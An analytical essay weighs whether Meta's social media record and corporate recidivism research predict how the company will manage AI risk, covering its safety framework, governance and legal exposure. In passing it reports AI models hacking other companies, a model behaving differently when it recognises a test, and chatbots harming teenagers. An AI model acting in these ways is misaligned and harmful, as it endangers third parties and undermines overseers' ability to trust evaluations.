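The starting figure has to be estimated from a group of companies, and there is no neutral way to choose the group. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Meta is a large American company, but it is also a social media company, a frontier AI developer and a company whose founder can outvote everyone else. Each of these groups could have a different rate of bad risk management. A likelihood ratio of 2 raises a starting figure of 10% to only 18%, but raises one of 60% to 75%. Two people who agree completely about Instagram can therefore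 disagree about Meta's AI because they started with different groups.

A narrower class, such as frontier AI developers, resembles Meta more closely but contains only a handful of companies with short histories. The narrowest class contains only Meta, so the only evidence is its own earlier conduct with AI. A sensible forecaster tries several classes and reports how much the estimate changes between them. Research on repeat offending can replace some of the guesswork with measurements, but researchers still have to choose which companies to count.

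The choice of reference class also affects the likelihood ratio. If nearly every social media company has a record much like Meta's, the record hardly helps distinguish careful social media companies from careless ones. Anyone using it as evidence would need to find the ways in which Meta was unusual. Putting Meta in a class of companies with scandals and then updating on those same scandals would count the record twice.

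### One scandal, many headlines

Double counting happens more often when a story gets retold. Haugen's documents, the states' complaint about children under 13, the New Mexico verdict and the August nuisance ruling all concern how Meta treated young users over roughly the same years, and the last two come from a single lawsuit. Someone who treated them as four separate pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the probability from 30% to 87%.

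Goldman uses likelihood ratios to prove that a second source strengthens the case only if it is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. For example, a thousand followers who believe whatever their guru believes are no better evidence than the guru alone, because they would agree with him even if he were wrong.

By this standard, an opinion column that repeats a news report about Instagram adds almost nothing. The jury's verdict adds something, because jurors saw the documents, heard Meta's defence and could have rejected the state's case, but it should count for less than a new scandal. Cambridge Analytica is closer to separate evidence, since it concerned privacy and an outside developer. Critics who list it alongside Myanmar and Instagram have a better argument than those who list five articles about Instagram.

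### Would it count against anyone else?

Selective use of a record is hard to spot because every statement in the argument may be true. A critic who cites only Meta's platform record can show that Meta has behaved badly, but not that it has behaved worse than its rivals. That comparison would need to include the records of Google, Microsoft and X.

A clean record can also mislead, because it is evidence of good management only if the company has had the chance to get into trouble. For a company that has run a platform, the invented figures give a bad manager a 20% chance of a clean record and an acceptable one a 60% chance, so a clean record should cut the probability of bad management from 30% to about 13%. Anthropic hasn't run a social media platform, so its lack of a social media scandal shouldn't change that probability.

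Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, avoided this problem when he responded to Zuckerberg's AI plans in August 2026. According to Fortune, he pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies, and asked what made Meta think that it "or anyone" could stay in control. His evidence was about AI, and he applied it to every developer. He didn't claim that Meta was worse than the others, and his evidence gives no reason to think so.

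### A test for using the record

Five questions separate evidence from an attack on Meta's reputation.

1. Does the speaker point to specific conduct that somebody has documented?
2. Is the conclusion about what Meta will do, or about a claim that outsiders can't check? If Meta has made an argument or published its evidence, the speaker should answer that instead.
3. Is there a reason to expect the same conduct with AI, and with the particular AI risk under discussion?
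4. Would the speaker draw the same conclusion about another company with the same record?
5. Does the strength of the conclusion match the evidence, counting each scandal once?

A statement that fails either of the first two tests is only an attack on Meta's reputation, or only public relations if it praises Meta. A statement that passes both but fails one of the others is weaker evidence.

*Mark Zuckerberg Is Out of Ideas*, a July 2025 article in Tech Policy Press, contains a criticism of Meta that works fairly well as evidence. Discussing people who use AI for deepfake pornography and harassment, it argues that because Meta had "hollowed out its trust and safety teams" and was courting the political right, "we should probably assume things will start out bad, get worse", until Zuckerberg has to issue another canned apology. The cuts are specific actions that readers can check, and the conclusion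 is a forecast of how Meta will behave. The pattern could plausibly continue, because a company with fewer people working against abuse will probably stop less of it. Courting the right is a much weaker reason to expect this. The criticism doesn't compare Meta with other companies, and people abuse every popular image generator, so things could "start out bad" almost anywhere. The remark about the apology is rude, but it is also a prediction. Overall, this is modest evidence about consumer AI harm and almost none about catastrophic risk.

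Statements in Meta's defence can also fail the first question. Bernoff's *Why I don’t trust Mark Zuckerberg and his “AI future for everyone”* reproduces a passage in which Zuckerberg proposes a philosophy with "balance of power as the foundation of safety". The proposal mentions nothing that Meta has done, so it doesn't answer the company's record on social media harms, and it gives a reader who distrusts Meta no reason to distrust the company less.

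Zuckerberg's case for empowering everyone is still an argument about AI, and Bernoff doesn't answer it. He says instead that a company that is behind in AI naturally wants to "empower everyone", and that Zuckerberg used similar language about community while Meta deployed divisive algorithms. Both points are good reasons not to take the idea on Zuckerberg's word. To show that it is wrong, Bernoff would need to argue, for example, that attackers gain more than defenders when everybody has the same powerful model.

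Meta says it has approved nearly 180 studies of social issues at Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, including young people's safety and well-being. This is a better defence because it describes something the company did. It would be stronger if Meta listed what the studies found and which products it changed as a result.

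## Do companies that broke rules before break them again?

Researchers have studied corporate recidivism, or repeated rule-breaking by the same company, for long enough to check whether a likelihood ratio of 2 for a bad record is realistic. Most of their work is on pollution, antitrust, workplace safety and false accounts, and much of it covers only whether companies repeat the same kind of offence. The argument about Meta requires evidence that misconduct in one field predicts misconduct in another, which is harder to show.

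### The same offence again

Edwin Sutherland, the criminologist who introduced the idea of white-collar crime, examined about 45 years of court and regulatory decisions against 70 of the largest US corporations. He found that 68 were repeat offenders and that the 70 companies averaged 14 violations each, according to *Longitudinal patterns of regulatory violations in chemical corporations* (Kluin, Blokland and colleagues, 2025).

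This sounds damning, but a record that 97% of very large companies share is almost useless for telling them apart.

Studies with broader samples find lower rates. Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*, reviewed 33 studies with at least five years of data each and found that a small minority of companies often commits a large share of the offences. In one of the larger studies, Simpson, Layana and Galvin tracked alleged accounting fraud, bribery, anticompetitive conduct and environmental offences at 3,385 big US companies from 1996 to 2013. Nearly 85% of the companies never or almost never offended, 12.5% offended occasionally and 2.9% offended often, though the frequent offenders improved over time. Sutherland's companies look worse partly because he chose giants and followed them for decades, which gave regulators many more chances to catch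 them. Meta is also a giant, so it is more useful to compare it with companies of its own size.

In 1992 the criminologists Simpson and Koper published a study of 38 corporations charged with serious antitrust violations between 1928 and 1981. They used event history analysis, which estimates how the chance of a new offence changes with time and circumstances. They found some signs that past guilty verdicts and tougher penalties reduced reoffending, but these results were not robust. A company's industry mattered much more than its punishment, and oil and car companies were especially likely to reoffend.

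With only 38 companies, the estimated sizes of these effects are unreliable. But if industry matters that much, a company that enters a new industry takes on that industry's risks, and its own record should count for less. Meta's record would then be a better guide to its next social media product than to its AI.

A company can also have a worse record than its rivals and still be improving. Simpson and Schell found that companies with more workplace-safety violations than others tended to have more later too, but the companies in their sample committed fewer offences over time. Critics who expect Meta to stay worse than its competitors and defenders who say it has improved could both be right.

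### Worse, or only watched more closely?

Nearly all of these studies count only detected offences, so a company can look like a repeat offender just because regulators keep visiting it.

The Dutch study of chemical companies gives some idea of how large this bias can be. Kluin and colleagues examined 5,975 inspections of 567 companies that handled or stored dangerous substances between 2007 and 2021. Inspectors found at least one violation at 94% of the companies, but the worst 11% (63 companies with more than 40 violations each) accounted for 34% of all violations. That works out at an average of about 59 violations for each of these companies and 15 for each of the others.

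The 63 worst companies also received 19.5% of the inspections. Inspectors found about 3.2 violations per visit at these companies and 1.5 at the others, so counting by visit reduces the difference from fourfold to twofold. (In a chart in the same paper, their share of inspections is only 12%, which would leave the difference at nearly fourfold.) These companies probably were worse, but the raw totals may exaggerate the difference.

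Even counting violations per visit isn't quite fair. Kluin and colleagues note in their review that regulators who find a serious violation come back to check on it and may find others while they are there. One bad inspection can therefore lead to another without any change in how the company behaves.

American water-pollution records partly avoid the problem, because plants with discharge permits must measure and report their own discharges whether or not an inspector visits. A plant could still falsify its report. Using these records, Simpson, Garner and Gibbs found in *Why Do Corporations Obey Environmental Law?* (2007) that companies with the worst environmental records did get more inspections and sanctions.

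Meta's platform record is much harder to adjust for how closely the company was scrutinized. Reporters and state attorneys general don't keep a shared log of their investigations, so nobody can divide the number of Meta's scandals by the number of times someone looked for one.

### From one field to another

Simi Kedia, Shuqing Luo and Shivaram Rajgopal came closer than most to testing the kind of inference that Meta's critics make. In *Profiling* (2017), they asked whether companies with bad records on product safety, competition, workers and pollution later misreported their finances. They used US federal data for 1994 to 2011 to rank each company against others in its industry in each area. They then averaged each company's total score over five years and checked whether companies with worse scores were more likely to misreport the following year, after allowing for size, age, profitability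 and several other differences.

The table compares a company with an average record to one whose record is one standard deviation worse, a moderately large difference.

| Sign of financial misreporting | Average record | One standard deviation worse |
|---|---|---|
| Any correction of published accounts | 12% | 13.1% |
| Correction of overstated income | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Accounting enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 0.44% | 0.55% |
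| Shareholder class action | 0.9% | 1.0% |

A worse record predicts more misreporting on every measure, but the increases are small. The largest relative increase is in enforcement actions, which are 25% more likely for a company whose record is one standard deviation worse, a likelihood ratio of about 1.25. If a company with an average record has a 30% chance of managing AI risk badly, and a bad record matters as much for AI as it does for accounting, then a company with a record one standard deviation worse has about a 35% chance, and one with a record three standard deviations worse has about a 46% chance. So a likelihood ratio of 2 is plausible only for a company with an extremely bad record.

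Stephanie Monteiro Miller's *Non-financial Corporate Misconduct and Earnings Restatements* (2024) found a stronger link. She studied 6,297 companies between 2000 and 2019 using Violation Tracker, a database of penalties kept by the nonprofit Good Jobs First. She compared years in which a company was penalized for non-financial misconduct with similar company-years that had no penalty. After a penalty, a company was about 7.5 percentage points more likely to correct its published accounts (a restatement) in some later year. The overall restatement rate was 22%, so the likelihood ratio is roughly 1.5, which would raise a 30% chance to 39%.

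A restatement can follow from fraud or an honest error, so Miller's result covers carelessness as well as dishonesty. This arguably makes it more relevant to AI, because a developer that tests its models badly is dangerous even if it reports the results truthfully.

Aneesh Raghunandan also used Violation Tracker but focused more on timing. *How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related?* (Raghunandan, 2019) reports that companies committing financial misconduct were more likely to break other laws in the same year, particularly by underpaying their workers. His findings about the years before and after make this result less straightforward for Meta's critics.

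### What connects underpaid workers to false accounts?

One explanation is that some companies have a lasting trait, such as a culture that tolerates rule-breaking. Another is that breaking different rules serves the same goal. A company about to miss its profit target can exaggerate its earnings and also save money by cheating its workers or putting off maintenance.

Raghunandan reasoned that if a lasting culture caused misconduct, wage theft in one year should predict financial misconduct in other years, whereas a temporary incentive should link only offences committed at about the same time. He found that offences with a quick payoff occurred at the same time as financial misconduct, but not before or after it. Offences with a slower payoff appeared only after the financial misconduct had begun, perhaps because false accounts hadn't been enough. He concluded that companies were responding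 to incentives and that culture was not the main cause.

Kedia and colleagues lean towards culture as the explanation, and both their five-year scores and Miller's penalties predicted later misreporting. These results don't necessarily contradict Raghunandan's, because the studies counted different offences and regulators may impose a penalty long after the conduct. But incentives can last as long as culture. A company under pressure to meet its profit target every year might offend every year, and we couldn't tell from the timing of its offences whether the pressure or its culture was responsible.

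Meta's reliance on advertising is a lasting incentive, so the timing of harms on its platforms is unlikely to show whether they came from advertising or from the company's culture. Comparing how Meta handles consumer AI harms with how it handles catastrophic risks is still the more promising test.

Size could also explain part of the link. A large company has more factories, employees and transactions, so it has more opportunities both to pollute and to make accounting errors. In one study that Kluin and colleagues review, companies with more facilities had more violations in total but fewer per facility. Kedia and colleagues controlled for size using each company's market value. Miller matched companies on characteristics such as industry, age, profitability, debt and type of auditor, but did not control for size directly, so her stronger result may partly reflect differences in size.

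When Kedia and colleagues paired each offender with a very similar company that had no violations, the link remained statistically significant for two of the four measures, corrections of accounts and SEC enforcement. Matching also shrank the sample, so the other two measures could have lost significance because the link is weaker or because there was less data.

The paper also addresses detection bias. If the SEC chose its targets by checking pollution records, polluters would appear to commit more accounting fraud even if they didn't. SEC officials who spoke anonymously said that the agency relied mainly on whistleblower tips and did not use a database of other agencies' violations. Bad records also predicted shareholder lawsuits, which the SEC doesn't bring. This makes detection bias a less likely explanation, though a well-known scandal could still attract both whistleblowers and shareholders'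 lawyers.

Miller found that clients of the biggest auditing firms restated their accounts more often, which she thinks is probably because those auditors catch more mistakes. A company that looks for its own failures can therefore end up with a worse record than one that doesn't. Comparing AI developers by the number of problems they disclose could be misleading for the same reason.

Kedia and colleagues found that the average record of the other companies in an industry had a larger estimated effect on a company's misreporting than the company's own record did. Both effects were statistically significant, so a company's own history adds to what its industry predicts. But a forecaster who studied only Meta, and not how AI developers in general behave, would probably miss the better evidence.

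### Do punishment and new leaders help?

Research on punishment gives limited support to the argument, which Meta's defenders could still make, that the lawsuits have forced the company to change. Simpson and colleagues found that inspections and sanctions had little effect on whether polluters reoffended. The review by Kluin and colleagues includes some studies that find laws or penalties reduce repeat offending and others that find no such effect.

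Whether a company breaks rules again may depend on how its earlier case was settled. *Crime and Punishment* (Shirley, 2023) studied US public companies that settled federal criminal cases between 2003 and 2018. Some pleaded guilty, while others avoided conviction by promising reforms, often under an independent monitor. After settling, the companies that promised reforms were less likely to face another criminal prosecution or an SEC accounting action, but more likely to break federal, state and local regulations. The study found no similar drop in prosecutions and SEC actions among companies that pleaded guilty. Prosecutors choose which companies to offer these agreements, so some of the differences between the two groups may have existed before they settled.

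Shirley also cites Gallo and colleagues, who found that companies committed fewer regulatory violations while a monitor was watching and more once the probation ended. Good behavior by Meta during its five-year decree in New Mexico would therefore be fairly weak evidence of lasting change. Meta has also broken an earlier order, a 2012 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which led to the $5 billion penalty in 2019.

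New leadership looks somewhat more promising. Kluin and colleagues report that a 1997 study by Simpson and Koper found companies offended less after a change of top management. Kedia and colleagues tried to separate the leader's influence from the company's by following 298 chief executives who had worked at more than one firm. The chief executive's identity and the company's past record each helped predict financial misreporting in six of eight tests. Misconduct therefore seems to depend partly on the chief executive and partly on the company.

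Nobody can run this test on Meta, because Zuckerberg has been its only chief executive. Putting Alexandr Wang in charge of AI is a smaller change than the ones in these studies, since Zuckerberg can still overrule him.

### How prosecutors weigh an old record

In September 2022 Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, issued a memo on how federal prosecutors should treat companies with a history of misconduct. According to the memo, a repeat offence may point to a company "without an appropriate compliance culture or institutional safeguards" (Arnold & Porter, *DOJ's Monaco Memo Reverberates In SEC Approach To Recidivism*, 2022).

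Under the memo, prosecutors should give most weight to recent US criminal cases and to misconduct under the same managers. They should generally discount criminal cases that ended more than ten years before the new misconduct began, and civil or regulatory cases that ended more than five years before. Past misconduct of a different kind can still count, but prosecutors should ask whether it had the same root cause as the new misconduct. They should compare a company in a heavily regulated industry with similar companies.

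Repeated violations can share a root cause, as the steel-pipe maker Tenaris shows. It settled with the SEC in 2011 over bribery in Uzbekistan. In 2022 it agreed to pay more than $78 million over bribes by its Brazilian subsidiary, and the SEC noted that Tenaris had failed to maintain proper accounting controls despite the earlier case. Such controls might have prevented the bribery in both cases.

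By these criteria, Meta's record is relevant to its AI but far from decisive. The 2026 judgments are recent, though they are civil and Meta is contesting them, and the 2019 privacy penalty carries less weight because it is older. Prosecutors also look at whether the same people run the company, and Zuckerberg still does. The root cause is the hardest criterion to meet for catastrophic risk, because critics would need to identify something that went wrong on Instagram and could also go wrong in a test for dangerous capabilities. They could cite managers who suppress unwelcome research, but not an algorithm that maximises engagement.

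The 2022 memo dates from the Biden administration, but its emphasis on recent and similar offences continued under President Trump. In May 2025, the Justice Department's Criminal Division revised its policy on when companies can avoid prosecution. Under the revised policy, a criminal case from the previous five years still counted against a company if the misconduct was similar. Prosecutors may no longer apply every part of the memo.

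Monaco also said that between 10% and 20% of the department's corporate criminal settlements involve repeat offenders. This is the share of offenders that already had a record, not the chance that a company with a record will offend again. If only 1% of comparable companies had a record, those companies would be far more likely than others to appear in a new case, but if 15% had one, they would be about as likely as others to appear.

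### Does a record of small failures predict a disaster?

Most of the offences in these studies are fairly common, whereas an AI catastrophe would be rare. The oil company BP is a useful example because it had two disasters within about five years. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers. On 20 April 2010 Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded, killing 11 people and causing the largest offshore oil spill in US history.

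BP's record seems to support the critics. The Texas City and Deepwater Horizon accidents happened in different parts of its business and under different chief executives, yet investigators pointed to cost-cutting in both. Kedia and colleagues mention Deepwater Horizon as an example of a company putting finishing a job ahead of how people did it. After Texas City, BP had promised to make safety a priority, much as Meta has promised to protect teenagers.

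Before the Texas City explosion, BP's managers judged safety largely by how often workers got hurt, and injury rates were falling. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic leaks well. Similarly, on the day of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, managers were on board to celebrate seven years without a serious injury.

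Workers slip on wet floors for different reasons than refineries explode, so the rate of slips is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Before the Texas City refinery exploded, there were better warnings: the US Chemical Safety Board counted eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same equipment. For catastrophic AI risk, the equivalent warnings would be near misses, such as a security breach or a dangerous ability that a developer found only after releasing the model. A developer's near misses should predict that risk better than its handling of teenagers' feeds does.

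BP is also an easy example to pick in hindsight, because its second disaster is well known. Exxon rebuilt its safety management after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and it has had no spill on that scale since. Two oil companies are too few to show how often one disaster leads to another, and researchers have few other cases to add.

### From accounting to AI

None of these researchers measured how companies manage AI risk. The nearest evidence, on false financial accounts, covers thousands of companies and events that happen every year. Frontier AI developers are too few and too new for a similar study.

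Using a likelihood ratio from accounting is therefore a guess, but it is better than inventing one. The measured ratios range from about 1.1 for a moderately bad record to about 2 for an extreme one, if the pattern Kedia and colleagues found extends that far. The upper half of this range seems reasonable for consumer AI harm, since Meta's users and incentives are much the same as on its social media platforms. The lower half seems safer for catastrophic risk. If the chance of bad management starts at 30%, these ratios raise it to between 32% and 46%. The starting figure depends on the choice of reference class.

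Research on corporate recidivism is also hard to apply to AI because rules on AI testing are new and incomplete. Researchers count violations that a statute or an accounting standard defines. A developer that skips an important safety test may break no rule, and a study would then count it as law-abiding.

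## How different are AI risks, teams and legal exposure from those of social media?

The likelihood ratios from accounting carry over to Meta's AI only if its AI work resembles its social media work. Someone defending Meta can give four good reasons to think it doesn't. Social media gradually harms some of its billions of users over years, whereas a frontier model might help one person cause a disaster in a day, and a company that manages the first risk badly could still manage the second well. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, arrived only in 2025, and his team has a written set of safety rules to follow. Section 230 shielded platforms from most lawsuits for decades but probably won't protect what a chatbot writes. And people can stop using an AI assistant they distrust without losing touch with their friends.

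If all of this were right, the likelihood ratio would be close to 1 even for consumer AI harm, so knowing Meta's social media record would hardly change a forecast.

### How the risks differ

| | Typical social media harm | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets hurt | Mostly users, many of them teenagers | Mostly people who never used the model |
| How soon harm shows | Over months or years, in surveys, complaints and usage data | Possibly all at once |
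| Testing before launch | Hard, because the harm depends on long use by real people | Partly possible, by measuring what the model can do |
| Undoing a release | Engineers can switch a feature off | Possible while the model stays on Meta's servers, impossible with open weights |

The middle column describes Instagram better than it describes Facebook in Myanmar. Other people's Facebook posts could harm Rohingya villagers whether or not they had an account. Myanmar is therefore a better precedent for AI misuse than the harms to teenagers on Instagram, though the hatred spread over years, which gave Facebook plenty of time to notice it.

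The two kinds of risk also overlap in scams. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the April 2026 version of its safety framework, counts enormous AI-run scams as a possible catastrophe. In Meta's scenario, an AI system grooms victims, moves their money and runs tens of thousands of realistic fake accounts. Meta's integrity teams have fought scammers and fake accounts for years, so their results are direct evidence about this risk, but they have almost no bearing on whether Meta can tell that a model would help someone make a nerve agent.

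Antonina Vykhrest, who used to work on safety at TikTok, writes in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025) that platforms mainly amplified what users posted, while frontier systems "generate, decide and act". But she thinks many AI safety problems closely parallel ones that platform safety teams spent two decades learning to handle. If she is right, Meta has more relevant experience than a developer that has never run a platform. Lessons from its mistakes could help it manage AI risks, provided that the people who learned them have a say over the models.

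Testing is the difference that most clearly favours Meta. Before releasing a model, a developer can ask it to break into a practice network and see whether it succeeds, without harming anyone. No laboratory test could have measured what five years of Instagram would do to a 13-year-old. Tests of AI models are still an imperfect guide. Meta calls the evaluation of these models "a nascent science", and one of its loss-of-control scenarios is a model that recognises a test and behaves differently during it.

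Meta has also kept its social media practice of testing a new product on a small share of users first. Before doing this with a model that is probably more capable than its predecessors, it promises a preliminary assessment of catastrophic risk, and it publishes the full report only with the wider release. Wang said in The Singju Post's *Alexandr Wang's Remarks @ AI Impact Summit* (2026) that 3.5 billion people use a Meta app every day. A trial on one percent of them would include 35 million people, though Meta could end it.

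Meta can't end an open release, so the framework has the company assume that attackers will retrain the model. Meta's testers attempt some of that retraining themselves to find out how dangerous the model could become. This is a sensible precaution that had no equivalent on Instagram, but it covers only the methods that testers can think of at the time, and the weights will still be available when somebody invents a better one. Meta also has less information about an open release than it had about Instagram, because other people run the model on their own computers.

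The speed of harm counts most heavily against Meta. On its platforms, Meta has largely noticed problems in the data and fixed them late, which does limited damage if the harm builds slowly. In *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay from August 2026, Zuckerberg applied similar reasoning to biological and chemical weapons. He argued that criminals have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, so "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge, then we should adjust our strategy". He also wrote there that developers should keep reducing these risks in their models, and Meta's framework requires safeguards before release, so this isn't a policy of waiting for an attack. But the first harmful example could be an epidemic, and his remark is a small piece of evidence that Meta has carried its habit of correcting problems afterwards into AI.

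Higher stakes could persuade Meta to give up that habit, because repeating it would have worse consequences. They don't by themselves make Meta more likely to repeat it.

The framework divides harms in nearly the same way as the table. It covers only outcomes that are immediate or impossible to remedy, and leaves harms that "unfold gradually" or can be partly repaired to Meta's other safety and integrity processes. A teenager's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot would fall into the second group. The defence that AI risks are different therefore mostly fails for consumer AI harm, because it is the same kind of harm as on social media and the same kind of process is supposed to catch it.

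### Who decides whether a model is safe?

The framework gives most of the responsibility to Wang, the chief AI officer, and the director of alignment and risk, whom he supervises. Testers first examine a version of the model without safeguards. Wang and the director then use the results to jointly assign the model a risk level, which determines the security and safeguards it needs. Meta withholds some of the tests from the staff who train the model so that they can't train it to pass them.

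Meta then assesses the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Research and product teams review this assessment, with reviewers from other disciplines "as needed". The framework is less clear about who makes the final decision. One passage lets either the chief AI officer or the director ask for more tests, demand more safeguards or approve the model. A later passage on accountability requires the chief AI officer's approval for deployment. Together, the passages seem to let Wang, as chief AI officer, release a model over the director's objection, but not the reverse.

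So Wang, the executive responsible for making Meta's models competitive, also decides whether they are safe enough. Critics of Meta's platforms make a similar complaint, that managers responsible for growth could overrule safety staff. Wang may well use this power carefully, and he must give the director enough people, money and computing power to do the job. But the director would be in a stronger position with a right to take disagreements to the board, which the framework doesn't provide.

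Meta is developing a procedure for employees to report violations of its own rules confidentially or anonymously, with protection from retaliation. Every report would go to its internal governance staff, the director and the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. Wang would therefore receive any complaint about himself, though the governance staff would see it too.

Above these two people, the AI work comes under the same oversight as the rest of the company. Every new launch at Meta must pass a risk review, governance staff periodically check how well product teams manage risk, and the board oversees compliance across the company. If Wagner is right that settled procedures make a company's past a good guide to its future, this shared oversight is a reason to take the platform record seriously, but only a moderate one, because Meta may have improved the review since the internal documents of 2019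 and 2020.

The framework gives the chief executive no role, but Zuckerberg likely has one in practice, since he personally ended the argument over whether to release Llama 2 openly. In his August essay he acknowledged that the heads of all frontier developers have "extensive authority over model releases". He wrote that nobody, himself included, should be the "sole decision-maker" on superintelligence. He also wrote that Meta "is implementing" a new arrangement in which its independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them.

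This would be a real improvement on the April framework, which gives the board only general oversight. How much it would restrain Zuckerberg depends on whether directors can refuse him. He chairs the board, according to Meta's *leadership and governance* page, and he has enough votes to decide who sits on it.

A dispute in 2026 gives some idea of what the directors will do. Meta wanted a new class of non-voting shares to raise money for AI, and Zuckerberg wanted to sell stock without losing control. According to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta deal explained*, the directors thought this was unfair to other shareholders and resisted for months, and the three who led the negotiations discussed resigning. Under the compromise, Zuckerberg can sell a limited number of shares without losing voting power, and he promised to remain a California resident for eight years, with some exceptions.

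The directors evidently don't approve everything Zuckerberg asks for, but he kept his control, and their last resort was to leave. After the directors agreed to the change, seven Chan Zuckerberg holding companies with about 56.1% of the votes approved it in writing, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), so it needed no other shareholder's vote. Zuckerberg will keep 60.6% of the vote, according to *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026). A director who wanted to block a dangerous model could expect to be heard, and perhaps to win a delay, but could not count on staying on the board.

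Meta's social media business has one outside check that its AI framework lacks. The Oversight Board, which Meta created after the scandals over Myanmar and foreign election interference, reviews its decisions about what people may post. *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025) credits Meta as the only social media company to accept meaningful outside oversight of this kind. Carozza and Nossel sit on the board and are hardly neutral, but critics usually leave out this part of the platform record, which favours Meta. The AI framework provides for outside experts "where appropriate" and gives them no power over a release.

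Wang's new team designs the tests and had nothing to do with Instagram's recommendations, so there is good reason to expect different technical work. There is much less reason to expect different decisions when a test result threatens an important launch, because Zuckerberg can still make the final decision.

### What can courts and regulators do?

Section 230 covers only information that somebody else provides. When a chatbot tells a teenager how to hide an eating disorder, the words come from the company's own model, although a lawyer could argue that they derive from the user's prompt and other people's writing. Carozza and Nossel report that legal experts largely agree that chatbots won't receive the protection that platforms have, but the question remains unsettled. The family of a 14-year-old who had killed himself sued the chatbot company Character.AI, which invoked the First Amendment.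 In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no final ruling on the issue.

Meta's legal exposure for its chatbots is therefore probably greater than it used to be for Instagram. The gap has narrowed because plaintiffs in 2026 got around Section 230 by suing over design and misleading statements. Anyone injured by a chatbot can also use those arguments.

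Greater legal exposure should make Meta more careful, but the prospect of liability was evidently not enough by itself in the case of its chatbots, perhaps because nobody had yet won a large judgment. In February 2023, during a Supreme Court argument about Google, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text might fall outside Section 230, so Meta's lawyers could see the risk before its chatbots launched that September. Two years later, Meta's internal rules still allowed romantic conversations with children.

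Lawsuits are a poor safeguard against catastrophic risk. The victims of an attack planned with an open model would have to show which model the attacker used and why its developer was at fault. Vykhrest points out that when other businesses turn a frontier developer's general model into products, it is harder to settle who should have prevented the harm.

Regulators can act before a model harms anyone. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and order a company to withdraw it, though this can't recover open weights people have already downloaded. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which for Meta would be about $6 billion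 based on its 2025 revenue.

American state laws are weaker. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the New Mexico jury punished Meta for similar statements about risks to children. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Meta takes in as revenue every three minutes. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. An Illinois law aimed at consumer harm has barred companies from offering therapy by AI since August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

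Meta's penalty in New Mexico for misleading the public was large only because the jury counted tens of thousands of violations. A misleading report on a model's biological risks might count as a single violation of California's SB 53. Prosecutors could add claims under ordinary consumer-protection law, and investors could sue. But SB 53's own penalty for misleading people about a possible catastrophe is very small compared with what Meta has had to pay in cases about teenagers.

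Federal law adds little. In June 2026, US government testing of new models was voluntary, and OpenAI and Google had joined the programme but Meta had not yet done so (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). President Trump has also issued an order meant to override state AI laws, so the state duties may not last.

Meta's defenders can fairly say that its chatbots face more legal risk than Instagram did in its first decade, and that the EU has serious powers over Meta's frontier models. But in the United States, their legal argument is weakest on catastrophic risk, which is the most important part of their case.

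### Do Meta's incentives reward safety?

Wang addressed the comparison with social media himself at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. He acknowledged that some people worry that Meta really wants to "get you hooked" and leave you staring at a screen. According to FinTech BizNews' *Our Vision Is Personal Superintelligence* (2026), he answered that a personal AI will know people so intimately that they "aren't going to hire us for the job" unless Meta does it responsibly. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Alexandr Wang* summarises this as an appeal to market incentives. By that reasoning, listeners should judge Meta by what it stands to lose, and its past would be mostly irrelevant.

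Zuckerberg extended the argument on 15 September, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that people won't want agents that "don't do what they ask", so any developer that neglects alignment "will fall behind" (AFP, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). He added that developers face "significant liability" if their models cause harm (Associated Press, 2026).

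Market pressure should work better on AI companies than it did on social media companies when users notice and dislike a failure. A customer whose AI assistant deletes her files or leaks her messages will know whom to blame and will quickly take her business elsewhere. She can also switch more easily than an Instagram user can, because her friends don't have to move with her.

Harmed users often don't leave, though, and the most affected may find it hardest to stop. The young woman who sued in Los Angeles testified that she had used Instagram since childhood. Meta's researchers found signs of problematic use in teenagers who were still using Instagram every week.

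This is a serious problem for Zuckerberg's claim, in his August essay, that if billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". Billions of people use Facebook and Instagram, so by the same test those apps would be aligned with their users' interests. A jury, a judge and some of Meta's own researchers have concluded that, for many teenagers, they are not. Zuckerberg could reply that people need to trust an agent that handles their health and finances more than they need to trust a feed of videos. That is true, but an agent that has learned a lot about a person would also be harder to replace.

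Even an agent that obeys its user perfectly can endanger other people. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers would prefer an agent that does what he asks, so user choice can reward harmful behaviour. Zuckerberg accepts that there must be "important legal and safety boundaries", and he argues that defenders will have more computing power than attackers, which could prove correct for cyberattacks. For biological weapons, he looks to government controls on physical materials and faster approval of new treatments. Those may be good policies, but they depend on governments, not on what Meta's customers prefer.

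Social media also left some of its costs with people who had no choice. Families and the public paid for much of the treatment that New Mexico's teenagers needed, which is partly why the judge ordered Meta to contribute to it. Liability is supposed to correct this by making the company pay.

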